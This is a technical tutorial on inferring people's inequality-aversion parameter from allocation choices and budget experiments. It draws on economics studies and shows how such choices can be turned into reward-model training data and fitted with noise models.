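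A more direct test for inequality aversion pairs an unequal allocation with an equal one that gives both recipients less, such as (8, 6) with (5, 5). Philosophers call choosing (5, 5) levelling down, and no judge who ranks allocations by a power mean would do it.

The levelling-down test detects only strong inequality aversion. A judge who values the sum of the payoffs minus c times the gap between them gives (5, 5) a value of 10 and (8, 6) a value of 14 − 2c, so they level down only if c is above 2. A pair in which the lower payoff stays the same, such as (5, 5) and (8, 5), detects any c above 1. If c is below 1, the judge never levels down with two recipients, even if they clearly dislike gaps. A low rate of levelling down is therefore compatible with widespread but moderate inequality aversion.

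Charness and Rabin included several such pairs among 29 short games, which 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley played for real money. In these games, the second amount went to the chooser. Given a choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400), 31% of 26 people chose the equal split, although giving the other person 350 more would have cost them nothing. When the alternatives were (800, 200) and (0, 0), none of 36 people chose (0, 0).

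Some of the 31% may have wanted only to avoid falling behind. Charness and Rabin cite a related experiment, by Charness and Grosskopf, in which the chooser always received 600. About a third of participants gave the other person 600 instead of 900, but 11% also gave the other person 400 instead of 600, which looks competitive because it creates inequality. When levelling down cost the chooser 25, only 12% did it, choosing 600 for each person over 625 for themselves and 1,200 for the other person. Levelling-down pairs are easier to interpret when the chooser is a spectator, who has no position of their own to protect.

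### Simple choices in the laboratory

Charness and Rabin also came close to using spectators. In two games, the chooser divided money between two other people and received a fixed payment, which was not revealed beforehand to keep the chooser from comparing it with the others' payoffs. When the choice was between (400, 400) and (750, 375), 46% chose the equal split, compared with 82% when the alternative was (1200, 0).

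For a power-mean judge, these pairs have widely separated cut-offs, at a p of about −10.7 in the first game and 0.63 in the second. If we ignore mistakes and treat the two groups as alike, about 18% of people have p above 0.63 and 46% have p below −10.7. The remaining 36% could be anywhere in between, including at the Nash product. These shares are rough because the groups contained only 24 and 22 people.

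Engelmann and Strobel asked introductory economics students in Berlin to choose among three allocations on a single decision sheet. The chooser was person 2, whose payoff in most treatments was the same in all three allocations. Amounts were in German marks, each then worth about half a dollar. The table shows four treatments with 30 students each.

| Options | How they differ | Shares choosing each |
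|---|---|---|
| (17, 10, 9), (18, 10, 5), (19, 10, 1) | The first has the largest total, highest minimum and smallest gaps | 87%, 7%, 7% |
| (21, 12, 3), (17, 12, 4), (13, 12, 5) | The first has the largest total; the last has the highest minimum and smallest gaps | 40%, 17%, 43% |
| (14, 4, 5), (11, 4, 6), (8, 4, 7) | The minimum is fixed; the first has the largest total and the last the smallest gaps | 60%, 7%, 33% |
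| (16, 8, 5), (13, 8, 3), (10, 8, 1) | The first gives both other people most; the last has the smallest gaps from the chooser | 70%, 27%, 3% |

We can't tell from the first treatment why people agreed. The second shows that the total matters to many of them, because 40% accepted a lower minimum and larger gaps to increase it. In the fourth, 30% took money from both of the other people, which reduces the total gap between the chooser and the others, but only 3% went as far as the last option. In a version where the first option paid the chooser 7 marks and the last paid 9, 77% still chose the first.

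The third treatment was the most disputed. Fehr and colleagues called it a clean test of inequality aversion against efficiency because the worst-off person gets 4 under every option. They repeated it with other participants.

| Participants | (14, 4, 5) | (11, 4, 6) | (8, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 economics and business students, Munich | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| 83 students of other subjects, Munich | 25% | 20% | 54% |
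| 58 economics and business students, Zurich | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 162 law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 15% | 52% |

Most non-economists preferred the allocation with the smallest total. Political views had no detectable effect, but women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the most equal allocation. In their survey, Engelmann and Strobel replied that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley participants weren't mainly economists and still showed strong concern for the total. They also cited a study by Kamas and Preston in which gender seemed to explain most of the differences between fields of study. But gender can't explain the results of Fehr and colleagues, who found that economists were still about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal allocation after controlling for it.

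The replication shows that the balance of opinion varies between groups, but it doesn't settle what the egalitarian choosers want. Moving from (14, 4, 5) to (8, 4, 7) takes 6 from the richest person and gives 2 to the second poorest. Engelmann and Strobel point out that anyone who gives the second poorest at least three times as much weight as the richest will accept that exchange. A power-mean judge with p below −2 picks (8, 4, 7) even with no dislike of gaps. Because the treatment holds the minimum fixed, pure maximin can't explain the choice, but a more general concern for people with less still can.

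Fehr and colleagues also objected to Engelmann and Strobel's conditional logit model. An exact equation links four of its terms (the total payoff, the chooser's own payoff, and the two Fehr-Schmidt terms for gaps above and below the chooser), so the analyst has to leave one out, and the results depend on which. Leaving out the chooser's payoff makes both gap terms insignificant, but leaving out the term for gaps below the chooser makes the total insignificant. The equation holds for any three payoffs, so choosing different allocations wouldn't have helped. With a spectator and three recipients, by contrast, the total, minimum and spread can all vary independently.

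Bolton and Ockenfels had groups of three vote on allocations and found people more willing to pay for equality than for efficiency, the opposite of Engelmann and Strobel's conclusion. Engelmann and Strobel replied that the votes offered larger gains in equality than in efficiency, and that perfect equality was always available. The disagreement illustrates why the percentage choosing equality means little without the pair's cut-off. Offering (3, 3) instead of (2, 2) against (4, 1) would make almost any group look more egalitarian.

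### Designing the questions

The analyst should space pairs most closely where they expect cut-offs to lie. Equal steps in p are a poor guide to spacing because the same change in p matters much less at low values. The equal split that is as good as (9, 1) gives each person 5 when p is 1 and 4 when p is ½, but it only falls from about 1.26 to 1.07 as p goes from −3 to −10. To tell very low values of p apart, the analyst needs large payoffs and fine steps. For example, a judge who prefers (110, 110) to (900, 100) has p below about −7.3, though no finite set of such pairs can establish that somebody follows maximin exactly.

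Adaptive selection needs fewer questions because it chooses each pair based on earlier answers. The analyst could start with (4, 1) and (2, 2). If the judge picks (2, 2), p is below 0 and the next pair should be (6, 2) and (3, 3). If they pick (4, 1), the next pair should be (9, 1) and (4, 4). Each answer halves the remaining range, so four questions can locate a judge on a ladder of fifteen rungs.

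If the judge makes an early mistake, though, the search permanently discards the half of the range that contains the judge's p. A more careful analyst assigns a probability to every candidate p, updates these probabilities after each answer and then asks about the pair expected to reduce the uncertainty most. The analyst should also repeat some questions and include a few with obvious answers, to estimate how often the judge makes mistakes. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten can disguise a repeat, because it leaves a power-mean judge's choice unchanged. If the judge reliably answers the two versions differently, the power mean is the wrong family.

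The ladder's equal splits may distort the answers. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that perfect equality has a special appeal, citing evidence from bargaining experiments. A few pairs without an equal option can check for this. For example, the choice between (8, 1) and (4, 2) has the same cut-off, p = 0, as the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because the two options in each pair have the same product.

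The order in which allocations are presented is easier to deal with. In one of their Berlin treatments, Engelmann and Strobel printed the allocations in two different orders for 34 students each, and 29 students in one group and 28 in the other chose the most popular option. They also printed each allocation's total to prevent arithmetic mistakes. This may have drawn attention to the totals, which could be tested by showing them to only half the judges.

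Events before the choice can matter more. The share choosing (400, 400) over (750, 400) fell from 31% to 6% in a game where the other person had just given up (750, 0) to let the chooser decide. Fehr and colleagues had some economists play an ultimatum game before choosing between distributions. In that game, one person proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The share choosing the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in one treatment and 25 in another. Von der Twer later ran a similar experiment and found no such fall. Until it is clear why the results differ, it is safer to present distribution questions on their own.

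Judges also need to know who the recipients are. Otherwise, each judge has to imagine facts such as whether the recipients are poor. In a study by Brañas-Garza, average donations in a hypothetical version rose from under 10% of the money to 62% when participants learned that the recipients were poor.

Real payments to recipients give spectators a reason to take the questions seriously, and paying out one randomly chosen answer is enough. Charness and Rabin report that some of their hypothetical questions suggested more inequality aversion than the paid games did. Engelmann and Strobel's students didn't know which of the three roles they would get, which might have made them think more about the total. When the experimenters fixed the roles in advance, the share choosing the largest total fell from 60% to 50% in one treatment and from 40% to 33% in another, but differences this small could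 be due to chance.

### Why chatbot comparisons say little about p

Ordinary preference data for chatbots rarely contains any of this. Suppose a user asks how a town should spend a grant. One response recommends a large clinic in the centre, and the other recommends small clinics in every district. An annotator may prefer the second response because they care about the worst-served residents, because they think small clinics treat more people in total, or just because they find it better written. Without a payoff for each resident under each plan, the analyst can't calculate a cut-off, however many comparisons of this kind they collect.

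Pardeshi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the payoffs are known. They acknowledge that payoffs are difficult to estimate, but cite earlier work that estimated them for 18 people and organisations with a stake in how a food charity allocates donations. A developer could instead write the payoffs into the responses. For example, one plan could save two equally large districts 9 and 1 hours of travel a month, while the other saves them 4 hours each. If the responses were otherwise alike and the annotator believed the figures, the comparison would have a cut-off at p = ½.

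## Asking people to divide a budget at different prices

A comparison between two allocations shows only which side of a cut-off a judge is on. To learn more from each question, economists draw a line of affordable allocations and let the judge pick any point on it. The slope of the line is the price of giving, or how much one person has to lose for another to gain one unit. Economists infer p from how a judge's choices change with this price.

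Andreoni and Miller (2002) introduced this method in *Giving According to GARP*. It builds on the dictator game, in which one person divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. In the usual version, each dollar given costs one dollar, so every division has the same total and equity never conflicts with efficiency. Andreoni and Miller varied this price from ¼ to 4. For example, a participant might have 40 tokens worth 3 points each if kept and 1 point each if passed on, so each point for the stranger cost 3 points, a price of 3. The 176 participants, all from economics courses, answered 8 or 11 such questions on paper with a calculator, and the experimenters paid out one answer chosen at random. With 40 tokens to divide, participants passed on an average of 12.8 when the price was a third and 8.0 when it was three.

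*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) moved the task to a computer screen. Each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates saw a graph with their own payoff on one axis and a stranger's on the other, and clicked on the allocation they wanted. A shaded area showed the budget set, which is every allocation the participant could afford, on or below the budget line. The computer drew 50 budget sets at random for each person, with different slopes and sizes. Fifty answers are enough to estimate p for each person separately, whereas Andreoni and Miller had to pool people who answered in similar ways.

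### How the response to price reveals p

Suppose a judge has m tokens to divide between two people. A unit costs one token for the first person and q tokens for the second, so if they receive x and y units, x + q·y = m. The judge maximises a weighted power mean of x and y with exponent p, weight w on the first person and 1 − w on the second. Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) utility function, and usually write ρ for p and α for w.

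At the best point on the line, one more token must add the same value whoever gets it, since otherwise the judge could improve the allocation by moving tokens from one person to the other. A token raises x by 1 or y by 1/q, so

w·x^(p−1) = (1 − w)·y^(p−1) / q

Solving for the ratio of payoffs gives

x/y = (q·w/(1 − w))^(1/(1−p))

and the ratio of spending on the second person to spending on the first is therefore

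q·y/x = ((1 − w)/w)^(1/(1−p)) × q^(−p/(1−p))

With equal weights, the first factor is 1, so only the price matters. The table shows how different judges divide 60 tokens when giving to the second person costs twice as much as giving to the first.

| p | Share spent on the costlier person | Allocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (60, 0) | 60 |
| ½ | 1/3 | (40, 10) | 50 |
| 0 | 1/2 | (30, 15) | 45 |
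| −1 | 0.59 | (24.9, 17.6) | 42.4 |
| −∞ | 2/3 | (20, 20) | 40 |

A higher price makes tokens spent on the second person less productive, which is a reason to spend fewer on them. It also leaves that person with less, which is a reason to spend more. The first reason is stronger when p is above 0, and the second is stronger when p is below 0. At p = 0 they cancel out, so the judge spends half the tokens on each person at any price.

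Budget questions can also separate three judges who gave identical answers on the ladder of two-person pairs: a power-mean judge with p = 0.3, one who follows Charness and Rabin's criterion with δ = 0.45, and one who subtracts 0.3 times the gap from the sum. The power-mean judge adjusts gradually, spending 46% of the budget on the costlier person at a price of 1.5 and 43% at a price of 2. The other two equalise the payoffs until the price reaches about 1.8 or 1.9, then give everything to the cheaper person, so their spending on the costlier person falls from 60% at a price of 1.5 to nothing at a price of 2.

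### Separating p from selfishness

In most of these experiments the judge is one of the two recipients, so w measures how much they favour themselves. Taking logarithms of the spending ratio shows how to separate w from p:

log(q·y/x) = [log((1 − w)/w) − p·log q] / (1 − p)

If we plot the left-hand side against log q, we get a straight line whose slope, −p/(1 − p), depends only on p. Once we know p, the height of the line at q = 1 gives w. If the judge makes no mistakes, answers at two prices are enough to find both p and w.

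The next table shows three judges who all give away 20% of their tokens when the price is 1. They have different values of both parameters, but they would look the same in an ordinary dictator game.

| p | Weight on self | Share spent on the other person at price ½ | At price 1 | At price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.67 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −1 | 0.94 | 15% | 20% | 26% |

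The method cannot recover p for people who keep everything. Their choices show that w is close to 1, but are consistent with any p because these people never trade their own payoff against anyone else's.

Even a well-estimated p may describe only how somebody trades their own money against a stranger's, and a judge could treat a choice between two strangers differently. To test this, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added an experiment with three-person budgets to the published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving*. The participant divides tokens among themselves and two others, A and B, at a different price for each person. We can treat this as two decisions, how much to keep and how to split the rest. If the participant values A's and B's payoffs through a separate, equally weighted power mean with parameter p′, the ratio of spending on B to spending on A is r^(−p′/(1−p′)), where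 r is B's price divided by A's. This ratio doesn't depend on the weight on self, so somebody who keeps 80% of the tokens still reveals p′ by how they divide the remaining 20%.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovitz, in *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, found a strong positive correlation between the two trade-offs. People who favoured efficiency when their own payoff was involved tended to favour it between strangers too. An estimate from a judge with a stake therefore helps predict how the same judge would choose as a spectator, but it doesn't replace asking them to choose as one. When only the spectator's view matters, it is simpler to have the judge divide the tokens between two other people. The analyst can then check whether w is close to ½, as it should be if the judge has no reason to favour either recipient.

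### Do the answers fit any rule at all?

Before estimating p, the analyst should check whether the judge's choices could come from any stable ranking of allocations. Suppose a judge faces two budgets of 60 tokens. In the first, B costs twice as much as A, and the judge picks (10, 25). In the second, A costs twice as much as B, and the judge picks (22, 16).

| | Cost of (10, 25) | Cost of (22, 16) |
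|---|---|---|
| First budget: A costs 1, B costs 2 | 60 (chosen) | 54 |
| Second budget: A costs 2, B costs 1 | 45 | 60 (chosen) |

In the first budget, the judge chose (10, 25) when (22, 16) would have left 6 tokens unspent, so they seem to rank (10, 25) higher. In the second, they chose (22, 16) when (10, 25) would have left 15 tokens unspent, so they seem to rank (22, 16) higher. No rule under which giving people more is better can produce both choices. This judge gives more to whoever is more expensive to help. Even a maximin judge would give both people the same amount, choosing (20, 20) each time.

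The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to chains of choices. If the judge chose A when B was affordable, chose B when C was affordable, and so on down to Z, then A must not cost less than Z at the prices the judge faced when choosing Z. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budget lines satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them.

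Real people nearly always break the axiom somewhere in 50 choices, so researchers measure how badly. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the fraction of each budget that remains when we shrink them all by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradictions. In the example, (22, 16) costs 54 of the 60 tokens in the first budget. Shrinking the budgets by just over 10% makes it unaffordable in that budget and removes the contradiction, so the index is 0.9. A judge with no contradictions scores 1.

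The score means little unless we know how someone choosing at random would score. Fisman and colleagues found that simulated random choosers averaged 0.91 with only 8 budgets. With 50 budgets the average fell to 0.60, and only 12 of 25,000 random choosers scored above 0.9, compared with 54 of the 76 Berkeley students. Andreoni and Miller's participants look more consistent, since only 3 of 176 scored below 0.95, but they faced a much easier test.

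People can also choose consistently without being careful or fair. Only eight Berkeley students had perfect consistency scores, and all eight always kept everything. A spectator who always gives every token to the person on the left would also get a perfect score.

GARP also can't detect levelling down, because people choosing on an ordinary budget line never gain from it. Andreoni and Miller tested for this separately with 34 participants. They fixed how many tokens each person received and let the participant set the value of every token, from 0 to 10 cents. Anyone who chose less than 10 cents reduced both payoffs. Eight people did so at least once, mostly when the other person had far more tokens, and one chose zero.

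### What people choose

Few people follow one of the textbook rules exactly. Of Andreoni and Miller's participants, 23% kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them, as the sum rule requires. At Berkeley, where participants had many more chances to depart from a rule, 26% kept everything, but of the 76 participants only two always equalised the payoffs and only two always followed the sum rule. Fisman and colleagues estimated p for 45 of the students, leaving out those who were too inconsistent or kept nearly everything. Of these, 22 had a p between 0.1 and 0.9 and 14 had a moderately negative p. The other nine had values close to 1, close to 0 or very low.

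Students at a leading university may not resemble other people. In *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) gave 50 budgets to 1,002 American adults aged 19 to 91, recruited from an online panel run by the RAND Corporation. The median p was −0.18, close to the Nash product, and 58% of people had a p below 0. Two people followed the sum rule exactly, and 85 always equalised the payoffs.

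About 31% of this sample put roughly equal weight on themselves and the stranger. Of this group, 60% had a p above 0, compared with 42% of the whole sample. If this group is a good guide to how spectators behave, spectators may care more about the total than the overall median suggests.

These studies call people with a p above 0 "efficiency-focused" and people with a p below 0 "equality-focused", which can mislead. A judge with p = 0.3 counts as efficiency-focused, yet with 60 tokens and a price of 2, this judge chooses about (34, 13), giving up 13 of the 60 possible units for a more equal split. The labels separate people who spend less on somebody when the price of helping them rises from people who spend more, and people in either group can care about equality.

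Groups differ widely in how they trade equality against efficiency. *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes a 2015 *Science* study of 208 Yale law students tested in 2007, 2010 and 2013. According to Boston University, efficiency-focused people outnumbered equality-focused ones by about four to one among the Yale students and three to two among Berkeley undergraduates, while American adults split about evenly. *Study suggests elite in US favor efficiency over equality* (2015) reports that the Yale students were also much more likely to make purely selfish choices.

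Such comparisons don't show why the groups differ. Economists, for instance, may have learned to value efficiency, or they may have chosen economics because they already did. Yale Law School's random assignment of new students to first-term instructors can help separate these explanations, since some instructors are economists and others come from philosophy or history. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, tested 67 students between a few months and more than two years after that first term. Students taught by economists gave more weight to efficiency and to themselves than students taught by humanists. The sample is small, but random assignment rules out students' choice of teachers as the explanation.

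In a second part of the experiment, the computer marked the points on each line that were best under the sum rule, the Nash product and maximin. Participants then chose the marked points more often, and Fisman and colleagues report that participants applied the ideas of fairness selectively, in ways that served their own interests. Naming the rules in instructions for annotators would probably have a similar effect.

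Economic conditions may also matter. *How Did the Great Recession Impact Social Preferences?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2013) compared the original Berkeley sessions with new ones held after the 2008 financial crisis. In some of the new sessions, both people started with 100 tokens and at least one had to lose some.

| Sessions | People | Average share of tokens kept | People who kept less than 99% | Median p among them |
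|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 76 | 79% | 61 | 0.09 |
| 2011 | 72 | 87% | 44 | 0.38 |
| 2010 and 2011, with losses | 141 | 91% | 71 | 0.54 |

The rise in selfishness is clear, but the rise in p is harder to interpret. Nobody can estimate p for people who keep everything, and there were many more of them after the crisis. If people with a low p were the most likely to become selfish, the median p among the rest would rise even if nobody's p had changed. Fisman and colleagues respond that this selection can't easily explain why the share of measurable participants with a p above 0.95 rose from 1 of 61 to 20 of 115. The study also compares only two periods, and anything else that changed at Berkeley between them could have contributed to the results.

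### Do these choices predict views on policy?

Doubts about dictator games long predate these results. List and Bardsley separately found that people give less when they can also take money from the other person. Participants may thus infer from the range of options what the experimenter expects, and generosity in the laboratory may partly reflect a wish to comply.

There is some evidence that p predicts other decisions. Fisman and colleagues cite their finding that Yale law students with a higher p were more likely to go into corporate law, and those with a lower p to work for non-profit organisations. In the national sample, people with a p of at least 0 were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have voted for Barack Obama over Mitt Romney in 2012, and 10.4 points less likely to be Democrats rather than Republicans. The weight on self did not predict vote or party.

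But the link with voting is weak. It appears only after controlling for personal characteristics and state of residence, partly because poorer and African American participants tended to have a higher p but also to support Democrats. Views on policy also depend on other things, including trust in government and beliefs about what a policy would do. A developer who wants a model to reflect people's views on taxation should ask them about taxation. The budget method is better suited to learning how people trade one recipient's payoff against another's when the consequences are certain.

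A developer also can't infer p from who the judges are, because all the personal characteristics together explained only about 4% of the variation in p. Women had a lower p on average, while the youngest quarter of participants and the quarter with the lowest incomes had a higher one.

### What one choice is worth

A budget choice ranks the chosen point above every other affordable point. Suppose a spectator ranks allocations by an equally weighted power mean with exponent p. The spectator has 60 tokens, faces a price of 2 for the second person's payoff, and picks (30, 15). Choosing this over (20, 20) implies that p is above −1, and rejecting (40, 10) implies that p is below about 0.33. Nearer points on the budget line give tighter bounds, and if the spectator makes no mistakes, the choice determines p = 0 exactly. A ladder of pairs would need many questions to reach the same precision.

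The advantage shrinks once judges make mistakes. If a judge misplaces two tokens, that single mistake changes every implied comparison, whereas separate pairwise questions would each have their own mistake. We therefore learn more from one budget choice than from one comparison, but much less than from the hundreds of independent comparisons it appears to contain.

Budget questions are also harder to answer. The judge has to understand a graph or do some arithmetic, and then choose among all the points on a line instead of between two options. At Berkeley, 22 of the 76 students scored 0.9 or lower on the consistency index, even after an experimenter had read the instructions aloud. The task doesn't seem to drive people away, though. Of the 1,043 Americans in the national sample who reached the first budget, 1,002 finished all 50.

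Choices at the end of the line are less informative than choices in the middle. At Berkeley, about 40% of all choices spent 5% or less of the tokens on the other person. Under a power mean with p below 1, the best split never gives somebody exactly nothing unless their weight is zero, but it can give them too little for the screen to show. With equal weights and p = 0.9, a person who costs twice as much to give to should get 0.2% of the spending. Researchers usually fit the demand formula with a tobit model, which treats a choice at the end of the line as showing only that the judge wanted to go at least that far. Budgets with prices close to 1 help because they make a judge with a high p more likely to choose a point between the ends.

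The estimate of p also depends on the CES formula, which implies that the share spent on each person depends on the price but not on the size of the budget. Consider a judge who first makes sure that both people get 10 and then maximises the total. With 60 tokens and a price of 2, this judge picks (40, 10), as p = ½ predicts. With 120 tokens they pick (100, 10), which implies a p of about 0.70. These choices are consistent, in that they pass GARP, but no single p fits them both. To detect such a rule, the analyst can repeat the same price with budgets of different sizes. The analyst can also use Afriat's theorem to set limits on what the judge would choose from a new budget, based on the observed choices and without assuming any formula. Fisman and colleagues did this for several students and got fairly narrow limits.

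### Turning budget choices into training data

To train a reward model on budget choices, a developer first has to describe each point on the budget line in text. If the choice is between transport plans for two districts, the prompt describes the budget, and each point becomes a plan that states the hours of travel saved in each district. The judge moves a slider along the line, and the developer records where it stops.

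The next step is to replace the continuous line with a list of, say, 30 points and treat the answer as one choice from that list. The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to this case:

P(judge picks a) = e^(r(a)) / (sum of e^(r(b)) over all points b on the list)

This is the conditional logit model that Engelmann and Strobel used. Suppose the judge picks (30, 15) from a list shortened to four points for this example. If the model currently scores (30, 15) at 2 and the other points, (20, 20), (44, 8) and (10, 25), at 1.5, 1 and 0, the judge's choice has a probability of 47% and adds 0.75 to the loss. Training raises the score of (30, 15) relative to the others.

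Software for training reward models often accepts only pairs, so the developer can pair the chosen point with a rejected point drawn uniformly at random. This doesn't bias the scores. If a and b are both on the list, the chance that the judge picks a and the developer then draws b is proportional to e^(r(a)), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to e^(r(b)). When a and b are paired, a is therefore the chosen point with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns.

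The developer has to draw the rejected point at random for this to work. If the developer always used the equal split and discarded the cases where the judge had chosen it, the equal split would lose every comparison, and the model would learn that people dislike equality. Points below the budget line also work poorly as rejected points, because the model would mostly learn from them that more is better.

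Drawing several rejected points for each choice makes better use of the data, but any mistake in the choice affects every pair made from it. If a judge answers 50 budget questions and the developer draws four rejected points for each, the result is 200 pairs but only 50 decisions. Giving each pair a weight of ¼ keeps budget questions from outweighing ordinary comparisons in a mixed dataset. When calculating margins of error, the developer should treat all the pairs from one judge as a group. The developer should also set aside whole budgets for testing, because otherwise pairs from the same decision may appear in both the training and test data.

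A model trained directly on choices by people with a stake would learn to favour whichever recipient was the judge. To correct for this, the developer can estimate w and p for each person, set w to ½ and use the resulting power mean to score allocations or generate new comparisons. For example, a person with p = ½ and a weight of 0.67 on themselves gives away 20% at a price of 1, but an equal split scores highest after the correction. The correction assumes that the CES formula is right and that the person would apply the same p to strangers. Spectators' choices require neither assumption, so they are the safer source when a developer can collect them.

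## Fitting a welfare rule to one judge's noisy choices

A spectator may pick (9, 1) over (4, 4) on Monday and (4, 4) on Friday without changing their mind about fairness. They may have misread a number or found the two options almost equally good. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. To fit a welfare rule to such answers, the analyst needs to model the mistakes as well as the rule.

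Pardeshi and colleagues give the fullest treatment of this problem. In their model, the judge ranks allocations among d recipients by a weighted power mean M with an unknown exponent p. The payoffs are known and positive. The weights may also be known, for instance because everybody counts equally. The analyst sees randomly drawn pairs of allocations with the judge's choices, and looks for the p, and the weights if they are unknown, that best fit those choices.

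In the simplest version, the judge never makes a mistake. In the second, the judge gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ρ, below ½, however easy the pair is. In the third, which is more realistic, mistakes are more common when the options are close:

P(judge picks u over v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(log M(u) − log M(v))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score of τ × log M. Pardeshi and colleagues call τ a temperature, but a higher τ here means less noise, so we call it the scale. Because of the logarithm, the probabilities depend on the two power means only through their ratio, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves them unchanged.

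### Why the number of comparisons grows slowly

With two equally weighted recipients, each pair has at most one cut-off, so m pairs divide the possible values of p into at most m + 1 ranges. All the values in a range imply the same answers, which means an error-free judge can give at most m + 1 of the 2^m conceivable sets of answers.

With more recipients, the preferred allocation can change several times as p rises. It changes only where

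w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p = w₁v₁^p + … + w_d v_d^p

Each term is an exponential function of p, and an equation with 2d such terms has at most 2d − 1 solutions. So as p varies, m pairs can produce at most (2d − 1)m + 1 different sets of answers. For 1,000 recipients and 15 pairs, that is 29,986 sets, fewer than the 32,768 possible combinations of answers. The VC dimension is the largest number of pairs for which every combination can occur. Here it is below 2(log₂ d + 1), and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to it, which gives the log d bound. Pardeshi and colleagues also prove that the VC dimension can be as high as log₂ d + 1, so the bound has the right order.

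If the weights are unknown, the analyst must estimate about d numbers instead of one. For any fixed p, the judge compares two weighted sums, so learning the weights is like fitting a linear classifier with d coefficients. Letting p vary too raises the number of comparisons needed to the order of d log d.

Random mislabelling multiplies both bounds by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 if 10% of answers are wrong and 25 if 40% are. The analyst can fit p without knowing ρ, because the rule that disagrees with the fewest answers is still the best estimate if mistakes are equally likely on every pair. For logistic noise, Pardeshi and colleagues bound the log loss instead of the error rate. With known weights, this bound doesn't grow with d, but it grows with the largest τ the analyst allows and with the ratio of the highest possible payoff to the lowest.

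The bounds are useful for showing how the required number of comparisons grows, but they are too loose for choosing a sample size. With two equally weighted recipients, the bound for error-free choices requires about 7 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within 5 percentage points of the best possible. A direct calculation for this case shows that 72 are enough.

### The algorithm and its results

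The fitted loss can have several low points as p varies, so an algorithm that adjusts p step by step to reduce the loss may get stuck at one that isn't the lowest. Pardeshi and colleagues show a pair of six-person allocations whose ranking reverses five times as p rises. They add a second pair and suppose the judge's answers to both require p above 6. Such an algorithm could stop with p between 3 and 4, where the rule still contradicts one of the answers.

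They therefore try 71 values of p, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. For each value, they fit the weights and τ by gradient descent from d + 1 starting points, then keep the p with the lowest loss. For a fixed p, the loss from a single comparison has no false minima in the weights. The summed loss over many comparisons could have them, but the algorithm usually reached a loss close to that of the true parameters. The search took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

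One set of tests used realistic payoffs, taken from the earlier estimates for a food charity's 18 stakeholders. Each stakeholder's utility depends on features such as travel time, poverty rates and the time since an organisation's last donation, so each organisation that might receive a donation had a list of 18 utilities. Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the judge by choosing a p and a set of weights and generating noisy comparisons from them. They then checked whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. The tests show that the method works on realistic payoffs, but they don't show what rule the charity's staff follow.

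With a true p of −1.62, the fitted weights and the predictions improved as the number of comparisons grew, but the fitted p remained unstable. It was more consistent when the true p was 1.62, probably because changing a negative p has less effect on the loss. In other simulations, with a true p of 0.9 and payoffs from 1 to 1,000, only 71% of the training answers were correct on average. The fitted rules still predicted more than 93% of error-free test answers when the weights were known.

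### Good predictions with the wrong p

Accurate predictions don't show that the estimate of p is right. The guarantees cover predictions on new pairs drawn in the same way as the old ones, and many random pairs have the same answer under every plausible rule. Suppose each option gives two recipients payoffs drawn independently and uniformly between zero and some maximum. The sum rule and the Nash product then disagree on one pair in twelve, as do the Nash product and maximin. An analyst who mistakes a maximin judge for one who follows the Nash product will predict about 92% of the judge's answers, although the true p is minus infinity and the estimate is 0.

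If one allocation in every pair gives everybody more, every value of p predicts the choices perfectly, so the choices can't be used to estimate p. The analyst needs pairs with cut-offs close to the values of p in doubt, as in the ladder of pairs described earlier.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, choose each pair based on the judge's earlier answers to recover the rule itself. They study harms instead of benefits, so p = 1 adds up the harms and p = ∞ counts only the worst-hit group. (Cousins shows in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* that, under the standard axioms, p is at most 1 for benefits and at least 1 for harms.) They measure the distance between two rules by the most their values can differ for the same outcome. For two equal groups with harms between 0 and 1, this distance is 0.21 between p = 1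 and p = 2, but only 0.03 between p = 10 and p = 20. The search therefore uses few questions on distinctions that hardly affect any decision.

If the weights are known and the answers contain no mistakes, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In tests on language models, the search needed ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. But the result depended on where the search began. All four models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, came out roughly utilitarian when it started at p = 1 and more egalitarian when it started at p = ∞. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the first questions anchored the models' later answers. The three noise models above don't account for this, since they all assume that mistakes on different questions are independent. Running the search from both ends can detect the problem with few extra questions.

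### Noise and p can imitate each other

Suppose a judge picks (9, 1) over (4, 4) 70% of the time, and the noise is logistic on log M. If p = 1, the power means M are 5 and 4, and a scale of 3.8 produces the 70%. If p = 0.75, (9, 1) is worth only 4.52, so the preference for it is weaker, but a scale of 7.0, which means less noise, also produces 70%. Distinguishing the two cases requires the judge's choices on a different pair.

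| p | Scale τ | Picks (9, 1) over (4, 4) | Picks (4, 1) over (2, 2) | Picks (36, 4) over (19, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.0 | 70% | 77% | 41% |
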